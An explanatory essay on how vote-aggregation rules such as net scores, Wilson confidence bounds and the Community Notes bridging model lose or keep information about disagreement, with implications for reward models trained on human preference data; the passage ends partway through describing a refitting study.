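# What Net Vote Scores Hide and What That Means for Preference Data

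## Three ways to turn many judgments into one result

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one result. Elections use such rules, and so do websites where users rate each other's writing. A forum uses one to decide which answer goes at the top of the page, and a social network uses one to decide whether a correction appears under a post. Companies that build AI systems also combine judgments. They ask people to pick the better answer in many pairs, then train a model to give the kind of answer people preferred.

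The simplest rule is the net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, puts one next to every question and answer. A user of its cooking site believed their answer had five upvotes and one downvote, but the page showed only a 4. The reply, in *How does show total of up and down votes work*, explained that clicking the number shows the upvotes in green and the downvotes in red. The user would have to do this separately for each post, because the page shows only the net score by default.

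A bridging algorithm is an aggregation rule that rewards approval from raters who usually disagree. The best-known example runs Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate those notes as helpful or not. At first, a note appeared once a high enough proportion of its raters approved of it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) recounts that X replaced that rule with a bridging algorithm on 28 February 2022. Meta now runs its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that a note is more likely to appear if two contributors who usually disagree about notes both find it helpful. Meta works out who usually disagrees from past ratings alone. X does the same by fitting a statistical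 model. The model's main output is the note intercept, the part of a note's rating that rater viewpoint and leniency do not explain.

A pairwise label records that someone preferred one of two answers to the same prompt (the text a user gives a language model). People who use Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, are occasionally shown two responses side by side and asked to choose one. Google's *Feedback* page calls this preference voting. Lambert gives a typical pair in *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other is a vague line about light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the explanation. This is one person's choice, so there is nothing to count yet. Aggregation happens later, when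 a developer trains a model on many such choices.

### What a reward model does

That model is usually a reward model, which developers want because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason for collecting preferences and says it is true of both people and AI models. Developers also train language models to imitate good answers as an early step, but somebody has to produce those answers, and nobody can write down a formula for what makes an answer good.

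A reward model is trained to predict human preference by giving each answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Developers most often build one from an existing language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a score instead of text. For each labeled pair, the reward model scores both answers, and training adjusts it to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. This adjustment uses the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula linking two answers' scores to the probability that one is preferred. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Developers train reward models because, after enough pairs, they can also score answers that no person has rated.

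The next stage uses those scores to change the language model. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The objective normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that training began with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when this penalty is weak, a small gap between two scores can move a lot of probability from one answer to the other, so a minor error in the reward model can turn into a major change in behaviour.

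There are other ways to train a model on preferences. In rejection sampling, developers have the language model write several answers, keep the ones the reward model scores highest, and train on those. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Some tasks don't require a model of preference because a program can check the answer, such as whether a sum is right.

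Reward models are still used for open-ended quality. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, has an RLHF stage for this purpose, and it shows how indirect the human part can be. Its developers collected no new human judgments. They took prompts from a public preference dataset, left its human labels out of the training, and used a publicly available reward model for every score. It is hard to say how common this is among the largest developers because, according to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

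A reward score, like a net score, gives each answer to a prompt one number, which is the same whoever is asking. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard method assumes raters are interchangeable and conflicting labels are noisy readings of a single truth. This is reasonable when people broadly agree about what a good answer is, but when they don't, fitting the model settles their dispute, whether or not anyone intended it to.

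### Three answers with the same score

Suppose 100 people can vote on three answers, P, Q and R. They belong to two camps, or groups of raters who tend to judge the same items the same way. Camp A has 60 members and camp B has 40.

| Answer | Camp A (60 people) | Camp B (40 people) | No vote | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 57 up, 3 down | 3 up, 37 down | 0 | +20 |
| Q | 12 up, 0 down | 8 up, 0 down | 80 | +20 |
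| R | 36 up, 24 down | 24 up, 16 down | 0 | +20 |

Nearly everyone in camp A likes P, and nearly everyone in camp B dislikes it. Nobody voted against Q, but only a fifth of each camp voted on it. Both camps split 60% for and 40% against R, so knowing a voter's camp doesn't help predict their vote. A forum that sorts by net score would rank all three equally.

This gives a test for any method of collecting or combining judgments: the method loses information when two different situations give the same output. Applying the test doesn't require knowing which answer is actually good. Any rule that reduces 100 judgments to one result will fail it, but many of the failures are harmless. If two members of camp A swapped their votes on R, for example, hardly anyone would want the output to change. To show that a failure matters, we also need a reason to think somebody would act differently if they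 could tell the two situations apart. A platform deciding whether to attach a correction to a political post has such a reason with P and R, because a correction that one camp almost unanimously rejects is different from one that gets a lukewarm majority in both.

### What "disagreement" can mean

P and R both have 60 people in favour and 40 against, which in everyday speech is the same amount of disagreement. But "disagreement" can mean at least three things. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of how language technology researchers deal with conflicting labels, separates differences between groups, stable differences between individuals, and inconsistency in a single person's answers.

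P is a case of opposed camps. Voters split on it along a line that also appears on other items, and a person's camp predicts their vote well. This is typical of contested content, which people judge differently because their values or beliefs differ. Camps here are defined by patterns in the ratings, so they may not match the groups Xu and Jurgens discuss, which are based on gender, race, age and political orientation. Xu and Jurgens also warn against inferring an individual's judgment from a group label.

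Differences between individual raters can be just as stable as differences between camps. One rater scores everyone generously, while another strongly dislikes long answers, regardless of author or topic. A model could learn these habits if it had enough ratings from each person, but they don't divide raters into two camps.

Random error doesn't persist like this. People misread, get tired or click the wrong button, and the same person might vote the other way next week.

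The votes on R are consistent with both individual taste and random error, and the table doesn't show which caused the split. To find out, one would have to ask the same 100 people again. If the split came from taste, roughly the same 60 people would approve the second time, whereas if it came from error, the total might again be near 60 but many of the people would be different. This matters because averaging over more people is a good way to reduce error, but when tastes really differ, it produces a result that suits some raters and not others. Splits can also come from the task rather than the raters. Xu and Jurgens list ambiguous text and unclear instructions, either of which can make careful people disagree.

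In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) study emotion labels that three research assistants gave to passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The assistants could mark a passage as having no emotion or leave it blank. Öhman and colleagues insist on keeping these apart because a blank is not a judgment that the passage lacks emotion, although the two can look alike in a crude tally. Most voting sites have no button for "I read this and have no view", so the 80 people who didn't vote on Q may have seen it and had no view, or may never have come across it. Telling these cases apart requires a record of exposure, meaning how many potential voters saw an item and for how long, which the votes alone don't contain.

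### What "timing" can mean

Time affects these methods at four points, and arguments about vote counts often run them together.

One factor is when an item was posted, mostly because that affects how many people see it. An answer posted at a busy hour, or five years ago, has had more chances to collect votes than one posted at a quiet hour or more recently.

The order in which votes arrive affects the final score only under herding, when the votes already visible influence later voters. Suppose camp A votes on P in the morning and camp B in the evening. If everyone votes independently, the score reaches +54 by noon and falls to +20 by night. If camp B goes first instead, the score is −34 at noon and rises to the same +20. Under herding, members of camp A who find P at −34 may be less willing to upvote it, or may never scroll down far enough to see it.

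The result also depends on when someone reads it. A reader at noon and a reader at midnight get different scores for P even if no voter influenced another. Bridging algorithms have the same problem. On Meta's platforms, a published note can disappear and reappear for two weeks as more ratings come in, after which its status locks. Anyone who copies scores or statuses into a dataset has chosen a moment to read them, often without much thought.

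Last, raters vary in how long they take to decide, which is separate from the age of the post. A rater who picks the better explanation of why the sky is blue at a glance produces the same pairwise label as one who hesitates for two minutes between two nearly equal answers.

### What a system publishes and what it stores

Systems often store much more information about votes than they publish, so the test for lost information can give different results for the published score and the stored record. Codidact, a smaller question-and-answer site, collects the same kind of votes as Stack Exchange but shows everyone both counts, for instance +12 and −1. Mithical (2020) explained on Codidact's discussion site that the aim was to make controversy easier to see. With both counts shown, readers could immediately tell Q from P and R, but P and R would both still show +60 and −40.

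To separate P from R, someone needs to know which people voted together on other items. Stack Exchange offers the public a searchable copy of its databases, but the copy leaves out users' voting behaviour, according to Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016). This means only the company can look for camps in its votes.

Community Notes on X is close to the reverse. An ordinary reader sees only a note under a post, or nothing, but X makes the algorithm and its data public. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the files list each rating with the note, the rater's identifier, the time and the choice made. The identifiers are pseudonyms, as *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) notes, but each rater keeps the same one across notes, which is enough to find camps. The files omit X's estimates of where each rater stands,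 because X recalculates these as new ratings arrive. Alimohammadi and colleagues recovered them by running X's published code on the ratings.

With pairwise labels, information can be lost between collection and training. Google records the prompt, the responses on offer, the choice, any written comments and technical details such as which model wrote the response. Lambert reports that some early projects asked raters to mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a simple choice before training the reward model. A developer who kept the original ratings can still use them, but one who only asked for a choice can't recover how strong the preference was. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer collected these ratings. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data together with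 the methods they used to collect it.

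## What a net score leaves out about disagreement

The net score is S = U − D, where U is the number of upvotes and D is the number of downvotes. Adding one upvote and one downvote leaves S unchanged, so every score fits many pairs of counts. With 100 possible voters, 41 pairs give a score of +20: 20 upvotes and no downvotes, 21 and 1, and so on up to 60 and 40. Answer Q, from the example of the two camps, is at one end of this list, and P and R are both at the other.

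A reader who sees both counts knows which of the 41 pairs is correct, but not how each camp voted. If all 60 members of camp A and all 40 members of camp B vote, and the result is 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes, camp A could have cast anywhere from 20 to 60 of the upvotes, with camp B casting the rest, which again makes 41 possibilities. Camp A cast 57 of the upvotes for P and 36 of the upvotes for R.

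The upvote share, meaning upvotes divided by all votes cast, is 60% for both answers. R gets 60% in each camp, while P gets 95% in camp A and 7.5% in the other. P's share therefore depends heavily on who votes, which matters when predicting what the next hundred readers will think. If the two camps voted in equal numbers, P would drop to about 51%, and if only camp A voted, it would rise to 95%. R would stay at 60% in both cases.

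### Other ways to summarise the votes

In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, Miller (2009) argues that neither net score nor upvote share is a good way to rank items. Sorting by net score puts an item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes (+1,000) above one with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes (+200), even though 55% of voters upvoted the first and 60% upvoted the second. Sorting by upvote share puts an item with two upvotes and no downvotes above one with 100 upvotes and one downvote.

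Miller's remedy is the lower bound of the Wilson confidence interval, which the statistician Edwin B. Wilson worked out in 1927. It treats the votes so far as a sample and estimates how low the true upvote share could plausibly be:

lower bound = ( p + z²/(2n) − z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the upvote share, n is the number of votes, and z sets how cautious the estimate is. A z of 1.96 gives the lower end of a 95% interval. For 60 upvotes out of 100, the numerator is 0.619 − 0.098 = 0.521 and the denominator is 1.038, so the bound is 0.502. When every vote is an upvote, the formula simplifies to n ÷ (n + z²). For 20 out of 20, that is 20 ÷ 23.84, or 0.839, so Q ranks well above P and R. The formula also puts Miller's awkward cases in a sensible order, giving 0.946 for 100 upvotes and one downvote but only 0.342 for two upvotes alone.

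Reddit, a network of discussion forums called subreddits, adopted this method for sorting comments in 2009. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) rewrites Reddit's code as a short script. The code uses a less cautious z of about 1.28, which gives 0.536 for P and R and 0.924 for Q. A comment with no votes gets zero. Codidact's *Answer scoring and ordering* describes a gentler variant, (U + z²/2) ÷ (U + D + z²), which is the middle of the Wilson interval instead of its lower end. An answer with no votes starts at 0.5, so it ranks above any answer with more downvotes than upvotes.

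The Wilson bound can be low because voters disapproved or because few people voted. Four upvotes and no downvotes give 0.510, almost the same as P's 0.502. The bound also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative group of voters. The formula assumes that every voter has the same chance of approving, which describes R fairly well but P badly. If only camp A had found P, its 57 upvotes and 3 downvotes would give a bound of 0.863, higher than the bound for Q, which nobody in either camp downvoted.

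All of these figures leave out people who saw an answer but didn't vote on it. Miller suggests that a "top rated" list might work better if it ranked items by upvotes per page view, since many people who find something mediocre never rate it. If all 100 people saw all three answers, Q would get 20% on this measure and P and R would get 60%, which reverses the Wilson ranking. Which order is better depends on why 80 people didn't vote on Q.

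A "controversial" ranking favors large, even splits instead of approval. One simple formula raises the total number of votes to the power of the smaller count divided by the larger, and gives zero if all the votes go one way. Fifty votes each way score 100, while one vote each way scores 2. P and R both score 100 to the power of 40/60, or about 21.5. The formula is handy for finding arguments, but it ranks R level with P even though camp had nothing to do with the split in R.

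| Summary | P | Q | R | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | +20 | +20 | +20 | How many people voted and how evenly they split |
| Upvote share | 60% | 100% | 60% | How many people voted |
| Wilson lower bound (z = 1.96) | 0.502 | 0.839 | 0.502 | Whether downvotes or a shortage of votes lowered it |
| Controversy formula | 21.5 | 0 | 21.5 | Which side was ahead |
| Upvote share in camp A / camp B | 95% / 7.5% | 100% / 100% | 60% / 60% | How many people voted |

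### Do even splits come from opposed camps?

Only the last row of the table distinguishes P from R, and most people outside a platform can't calculate it. An even split might still be a useful clue if most even splits on real sites come from opposed camps.

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, could test this because Disqus, which runs comment sections for other sites, gave them records of who voted on what. The data covered about 140 million votes on 42 million comments from March 2012 to August 2013 on CNN, the political news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop.

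For each comment with at least ten votes, including at least one upvote and one downvote, the researchers built a network of its voters. They linked two voters if one had voted on the other in the 30 days before the comment appeared, and marked the link positive for an upvote and negative for a downvote. They then counted a group of three linked voters as "balanced" if all three links were positive, like three friends, or if one was positive and two were negative, like two friends with a common enemy. A network with many balanced groups divides neatly into sides. Since some balance arises by chance, they compared each network with a copy in which they had randomly shuffled the marks.

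On all four sites, balance was highest when upvotes and downvotes were about equal. Links between upvoters and downvoters were also scarcest in those cases, so the two sides mostly weren't voting on each other. An even split on these sites was therefore more likely to look like P than a lopsided one was. This is an average over many comments, so it doesn't show which kind of split any one comment had. It's also unclear how well the pattern applies to a site about cooking or programming, where fewer questions divide people into lasting sides.

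The study also gives a reason to be careful with high upvote shares. On Breitbart, IGN and Allkpop, the people who upvoted an almost unanimously popular comment had often voted on each other's comments before, which suggests a tight group. On CNN, upvotes for popular comments tended to come from several separate groups. A 95% share might therefore mean that everyone liked a comment, or that only one camp voted on it.

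Typical upvote shares also differ by site. Among comments with at least ten votes, the bottom quarter had upvote shares of 73% or less on CNN and 96% or less on Breitbart. A comment with 90% approval would have been in the bottom quarter on Breitbart but not on CNN.

### What Reddit and Stack Exchange show

Reddit shows a net score beside each post and comment. For posts, it also gives a rough upvote share, as Techwalla's *How to See the Downvotes in Reddit* explains. O'Neil (2018) points out in *An Explanation of Estimating Vote Counts* that these two numbers are enough to estimate the upvote and downvote totals. If S is the net score and p is the upvote share, the number of votes is S ÷ (2p − 1), so a post at +20 with 60% upvotes has 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 votes.

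This method is least precise for the most divided posts. If the percentage is rounded to a whole number, a post at +20 with 60% positive votes has between about 95 and 105 votes, but one at +20 with 51% could have anywhere from about 670 to 2,000. At exactly 50%, the net score is 0 and the total can't be recovered. When LessWrong, a discussion forum, added the percentage of positive votes to its comments, a user remarked in *[minor] Separate Upvotes and Downvotes Implimented* that a comment at 0 could have one vote each way or fifty.

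Researchers studying Reddit have had two numbers to work with, a post's net score and its upvote share. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit's public data service to record r/popular, a feed of trending posts, every two minutes for about 11 months in 2022 and 2023. In its sample of 10,000 posts, the median net score was 13,697 and the median upvote share was 93%. A post with both values would have had about 15,900 votes, including some 1,100 downvotes that the net score alone doesn't show.

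Even this access is ending. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes Reddit staff as saying they would start cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and end the remaining public access in March. Apps will have to move to Reddit's own developer platform.

Reddit used to display separate upvote and downvote totals for posts, and a popular browser add-on revealed them for comments. Reddit deliberately distorted these totals to hinder spammers, a practice known as vote fuzzing. In mid-2014 it removed them and put a "% like it" figure on posts instead. The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site’s new voting system* reports two reasons that Chad Birch, a Reddit employee, gave at the time. Fake downvotes made posts near the top of the site drift towards 55% approval, which gave the false impression that the site was very negative. Showing the true totals would have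 made it easy to work out how Reddit caught cheats.

A net score can't show whether someone has added equal numbers of fake upvotes and downvotes. If a post has 2,100 upvotes and 100 downvotes, adding 8,900 fake votes each way lowers its upvote share from 95% to 55% but leaves its net score at +2,000.

Users objected that in a small subreddit, a post with one upvote and a post with 20 would both show 100%. Those posts would still have different net scores. But comments lost their separate upvote and downvote totals without gaining a percentage, so a comment at +1 could have one upvote, or 30 upvotes and 29 downvotes.

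Stack Exchange shows separate upvote and downvote counts only to users with enough reputation, the points it awards for well-received posts. Its public database leaves out who cast the votes. Disqus once listed the people who had downvoted a comment. It later let the sites that use it hide both the list and the downvote count, according to Disqus' *want to hide your downvotes*.

### Agreement and usefulness on one button

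Even a complete list of votes and voters leaves some doubt about what people meant by their votes. Reddit's rules ask people to upvote what contributes to a conversation and downvote what doesn't, but they often downvote opinions they disagree with, according to Infinum's *Orbiting Around Reddit's Rating System*. Codidact tells its users not to vote on personal opinion, such as by upvoting a post on a religion site because it comes from the "right" denomination. A reader who finds an answer well argued but wrong has only one vote to express both judgments, and readers will differ in how they use it.

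*Why reddit style voting is actually great*, an essay on the forum The Motte, defends votes as an accurate measure of what people like. The author, a moderator there, says their own lowest-scoring comments include defences of open borders and race blindness, both unpopular views on the forum, and that hiding the scores wouldn't make anyone like the comments more. This is a good argument against abolishing voting, but it doesn't help a reader looking for the best case for open borders, because the score would steer them away from it. One reply to the essay proposes four separate votes, for insight, concision, enjoyment and agreement.

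Some evidence suggests that votes reflect much besides the quality of the writing. Cheng and colleagues had ten paid workers mark each of 171 comments good or bad without seeing the author's name. The proportion who said "good" accounted for only about 12% of the variation in upvote share (R² = 0.12). Some of the remaining variation must be noise, and outsiders may have missed what made a comment good in context, but agreement with the comment and the author's reputation could still explain much of it.

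LessWrong tries to separate the two judgments by letting readers vote on each comment twice, once for its overall quality and once for whether they agree with it. A reader can then upvote an argument and still disagree with its conclusion. Voters may not keep the two apart, since people tend to find arguments for their own side more convincing. The agreement score is also a net figure, so a score of +20 could hide a split like P's.

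Comparing readers' votes with someone else's choices is another way to see what the votes reward. In *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) studied 1.2 million comments on 5,874 articles from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, published in September and October 2022. Readers there can vote comments up or down, while journalists and forum staff pin a few comments to the top of a discussion. In the 1,511 discussions with pinned comments, they compared those comments with an equal number of readers' favourites. They measured overlap as the number of comments on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

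Ranking readers' favourites by upvotes alone gave an average overlap of 59.5% with the editors' list. Ranking them by net score, which subtracts downvotes, lowered the overlap to 54.8%. Both figures probably overstate the agreement, because pinning a comment brings it more readers and so more upvotes. They are still far higher than the 17.2% that Juarez Miro found at the *New York Times* in 2022, so the gap between readers and editors seems to vary a lot between newspapers.

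Editors' picks aren't a neutral standard of quality either. Compared with readers, editors favoured longer comments with a more varied vocabulary, while readers favoured comments that stuck closely to the article's subject and came from authors with many followers.

The same study shows how a net score can hide a reaction. Comments that addressed someone directly as "you" got about 7% more upvotes and 33% more downvotes than otherwise similar comments. The average comment had 5.4 upvotes and 1.4 downvotes, so that is roughly 0.4 extra upvotes and 0.5 extra downvotes, which almost cancel out in the net score.

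### Where a net score is good enough

Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, considered switching to the Wilson bound and was unconvinced. Its post *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) calls the method a clear improvement for Reddit but points out that a Stack Overflow question rarely has more than 30 answers, so readers could look through most of them however they were sorted. The post also raises the concern that people would find it confusing to see a lower score ranked above a higher one. It describes a net score as "immediately understandable", whatever its problems.

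A net score is also easy to implement, because a site needs only one running total per answer and doesn't have to identify camps of voters, estimate anything or explain a formula.

The strongest point in favour of net scores is that they lose little information when voters broadly agree. If every answer on a page has an upvote share of about 95%, then every net score is about 90% of the number of votes, and sorting by net score, upvotes or total votes gives the same order. That order mostly reflects how many people voted, which depends on when an answer appeared and who saw it. Voters probably agree this much on many technical questions, because they can try an answer and see whether it works.

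People also seem to read votes in roughly this way. Cheng and colleagues asked 66 paid workers how they would feel about receiving various combinations of up to 20 upvotes and 20 downvotes on a comment. Net score accounted for 88% of the variation in their average answers, upvote share for 92%, and the number of upvotes alone for only 41%. For small numbers of votes, at least, an author who sees only the net score learns most of what the full vote counts would convey.

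This defence is convincing for sorting answers to a programming question. It is much weaker for contested content, and when people use the score outside the site as a measure of quality, as some builders of AI training data do. Even on Stack Overflow, a lack of downvotes doesn't prove that people agree. The 2009 post says that voters there lose some reputation when they downvote, and predicts that downvotes will therefore be much rarer than on Reddit. An answer with 20 upvotes and no downvotes may have had critics who didn't think downvoting it was worth losing reputation.

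## What Community Notes measures when it looks for agreement across camps

Community Notes can separate P from R because it records how each person rated other notes, but its first rule did not use those records. In 2021, when the programme was called Birdwatch, it recommended a note if at least 84% of the note's ratings were positive.

Suppose P, Q and R are notes instead of answers, with upvotes as "helpful" ratings and downvotes as "not helpful" ones. Once everyone has rated them, Q passes with 100% helpful ratings, and P and R fail with 60%. But if only camp A has rated P so far, 95% of its ratings are helpful and P passes too.

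### The parts of a predicted rating

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who all worked at Twitter, describe the replacement in *Birdwatch*. Their model tries to predict the rating that each person gives each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. (Raters can now also choose "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5.) The prediction is a sum:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

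The first term, μ, is one number for the whole system and reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. In the programme's first 45 weeks, about 58% of ratings were "helpful". The rater intercept reflects one person's leniency. Someone who approves of nearly every note has a high intercept, so their approval of any particular note is weak evidence that it is good.

The last term accounts for viewpoint. Each rater and each note has a polarity factor, a number that places them on a line. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates these factors from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics, and people who judge the same notes the same way end up close together.

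That leaves the note intercept, which is high when people like a note more than their leniency and viewpoint would predict.

Recommender systems use the same kind of model for nearly the opposite purpose. A film site would use the factors to show each person films that people with similar tastes enjoy, whereas Community Notes uses them to discount approval that a rater's side already explains. Community Notes also gives each note one intercept for all readers.

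### Fitting the model to P, Q and R

To solve a small version of the model by hand, we place every member of camp A at +1 and every member of camp B at −1, set μ and the rater intercepts to zero, and ignore the penalties that X adds. The predicted approval rate is then intercept + factor in camp A and intercept − factor in camp B. For P, these rates must equal 0.95 and 0.075, so the intercept is 0.5125 and the factor is 0.4375.

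| Note | Approval in camp A | Approval in camp B | Raw share | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.5125 | 0.4375 |
| Q | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

In this version, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, so each camp counts equally regardless of its size. If camp A had 6,000 members instead of 60, P's raw share would rise to about 94%, but its intercept would stay at 0.5125.

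P and R now have different scores, but the gap is small because near-unanimous support in one camp offsets much of the hostility in the other. The intercept can also lose information in the same way as a net score. A note with 100% approval in camp A and 20% in camp B would have an intercept of 0.60, the same as R's. Its factor would be 0.40 and R's is zero, so the full model distinguishes them, but a rule based only on intercepts would not.

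The toy intercepts are not comparable with X's threshold, which shows a note when its intercept reaches 0.40. Setting μ to 0.5 instead of zero would lower all three toy intercepts by 0.5, to 0.0125, 0.50 and 0.10, without changing any prediction. X's model also estimates each rater's leniency and position, and its penalties pull every estimate towards zero.

### Why the model tries viewpoint first

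The model chooses all its numbers together, to make this total as small as possible:

total = sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts, including μ²) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two are penalties on large numbers, which reduce overfitting when there are only a few ratings. The penalty for an intercept is five times the penalty for a factor of the same size, so when either could explain a set of ratings, the model mostly uses the factor.

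The effect appears when only camp A has rated P. In the toy version with μ at 0.5 and the penalties added, camp A's approval is 0.95, so the note's intercept and factor must add up to the remaining 0.45. Every rater so far is at +1, so the ratings don't determine the split. Equal penalties of 0.03 would divide the 0.45 evenly, at about 0.225 each. With X's penalties, the intercept gets only about 0.075 and the factor gets 0.375. The model therefore attributes most of the approval above μ to camp A's viewpoint until ratings from the other camp support a higher intercept.

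Once camp B's 40 ratings come in, they determine the result and the penalties hardly matter. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), who refitted the model in *Two Fault Lines*, explain that the penalty on each note is fixed while the weight of its ratings grows with their number, so the pull towards zero is strongest when a note has few ratings.

Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they were more worried about showing bad notes than about missing good ones. They gave each rater and note a single factor because they had little data, with a median of four ratings per note before filtering. They expected to add more factors as the programme grew.

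### From an intercept to a decision

In the 2022 design, a note was "Helpful" if its intercept was at least 0.40, "Not Helpful" if it was −0.08 or lower, and "Needs More Ratings" if it was in between. The upper threshold is still 0.40, but Alimohammadi and colleagues give the lower one as −0.05.

Several filters also affect the result. In the original version, a note needed at least five ratings and a rater needed to have made at least ten. The model ran once to assign provisional statuses and again after some raters were removed. Those removed were raters whose early ratings matched the provisional statuses less than 66% of the time and people who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. Community Notes documentation from 2024 still describes a ten-rating minimum and a filter for contributors with low scores.

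The filter on raters keeps careless and hostile people out of the final calculation, but it may also remove people who honestly and repeatedly disagree with the outcome. The intercept therefore measures agreement across viewpoints only among people whose past ratings have tended to match the outcome.

X has added other safeguards since. Community Notes (2025) describes a rule, introduced that February, that averages the ratings on each side of the line separately. A note becomes Not Helpful if its average rating is 0.4 or less on each side, the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less, and at least three people on each side have rated it. A note averaging 0.3 on one side and 0.2 on the other would meet the rating thresholds, but P wouldn't, because camp A likes it. Another rule raises the threshold for a note, or blocks it altogether, when more raters mark it "incorrect" than the model predicts.

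Andreou and Sirivianos list further checks as of 2026, including minimum numbers of helpful ratings. One check requires a note's factor to be less than 0.5 in either direction, so a polarised note can't pass on a high intercept alone. X also runs versions of the model on subsets of the data, such as ratings from countries where the programme is new or ratings of notes on one topic. The topic versions skip the filter on raters because it would leave too little data.

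These safeguards make the system harder to game, but *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) concludes that it is still susceptible to coordinated rating.

### Did bridging work better than majority rule?

Wojcik and colleagues tested their method in a December 2021 survey of Twitter users who weren't in the programme. They showed some people a potentially misleading tweet and others the same tweet with a note attached. Notes that the bridging model favoured made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. Democrats rated the bridging model's notes about three percentage points more helpful than those from the comparison methods, and Republicans about ten points more.

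The 41% figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers used the same survey to choose between candidate algorithms. A second survey in April 2022, with nearly 16,000 respondents, found a 26% reduction. It used a lower threshold for including notes than Twitter used for displaying them, which may partly explain the smaller reduction. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

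These surveys measured how notes affected readers. Bertani and colleagues studied how raters behaved when the rule changed in February 2022. They compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using English-language data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, with contributors active in both periods counted twice. They fitted the bridging model to both periods, including the earlier one, when majority rule decided what people saw.

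Raters and notes both became less polarised. Before the switch, their positions on the line formed two clear humps, one on each side, and afterwards the humps were less distinct. The change happened gradually over several months, as one might expect if people were adjusting to a new rule.

Bertani and colleagues also drew a network linking raters to the note writers they had consistently rated up or down. They measured how neatly the network split into two opposing sides, compared with copies that had the positive and negative links shuffled. The score, where zero means no neater than chance, fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Negative links rose from 32% to 39% of all links, so people became more critical of each other but less consistently along camp lines. Part of the reason may be that new contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome, and it is easier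 to reject a note for an obvious flaw than to check that its sources support it.

The bridging rule classified a smaller share of notes than majority rule because it requires broader agreement, although its share grew over time. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how a platform weighs missing corrections against one-sided ones.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Bertani and colleagues asked outside evaluators to judge 160 notes, 80 from each period, with ten people rating each note. Each note's score was the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who didn't, which is also a kind of net score. The average rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155). Because the researchers drew the notes at random, whatever their status, the test compares what people wrote in the two periods and provides little evidence about whether the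 bridging rule picked better notes to display.

The design can't prove that the new rule caused any of these changes. X switched everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and the number of people rating notes roughly doubled. The main results held when Bertani and colleagues looked only at contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers are unlikely to account for all of the change. But the subjects people were arguing about may have changed too.

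### Disagreement that doesn't fit on one line

R's factor is zero because knowing a rater's camp doesn't help predict their rating, but the split in R could still follow some other line. Suppose that all 60 people who found it helpful trust public institutions, all 40 who didn't are suspicious of them, and both kinds of people exist in each camp. R would then be as divisive as P, but along a line the model doesn't have, so the model would make R look like a note that everybody finds mildly helpful. Adding that line to the toy version would change R's intercept from 0.60 to 0.50 and give it a factor of 0.50 on the new line.

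Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether this happens on X. They refitted the basic model with two factors for each rater and each note instead of one, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by 1.1 million raters from the public data released on 14 June 2026.

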